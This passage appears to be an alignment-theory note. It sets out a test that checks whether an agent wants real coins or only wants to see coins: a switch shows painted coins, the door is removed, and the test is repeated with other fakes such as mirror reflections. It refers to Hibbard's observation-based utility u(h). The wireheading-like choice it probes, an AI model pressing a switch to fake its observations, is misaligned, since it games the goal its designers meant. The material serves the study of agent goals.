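1. The tester lets the agent try the switch and discover that real coins open a door but painted ones don't. The agent does no further training, so it can only use what it remembers.
2. The tester checks that the agent has understood this, for example by seeing whether it stops taking painted coins to the door.
3. The tester removes the door, so that nothing the agent sees later depends on whether its coins were real.
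4. The agent can now collect one real coin, or press the switch and see two painted coins.

An agent that wants to see as many coins as possible should press the switch, while one that wants coins should leave it alone. Removing the door matters because an agent whose goal is about what it sees might otherwise prefer the real coin in order to see what is behind the door. The tester should also repeat the test with other kinds of fake coin, such as reflections in mirrors, in case the agent has only learned to avoid switches.

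If the agent keeps choosing real coins, the test rules out the goal of seeing as many coins as possible. It can't rule out every goal that doesn't refer to the world, because Hibbard's u(h) is itself a function of actions and observations, so some rule for ranking histories will always fit the same choices. But such a rule needs another clause for each new kind of fake, while the goal of collecting coins explains all the choices without added clauses.
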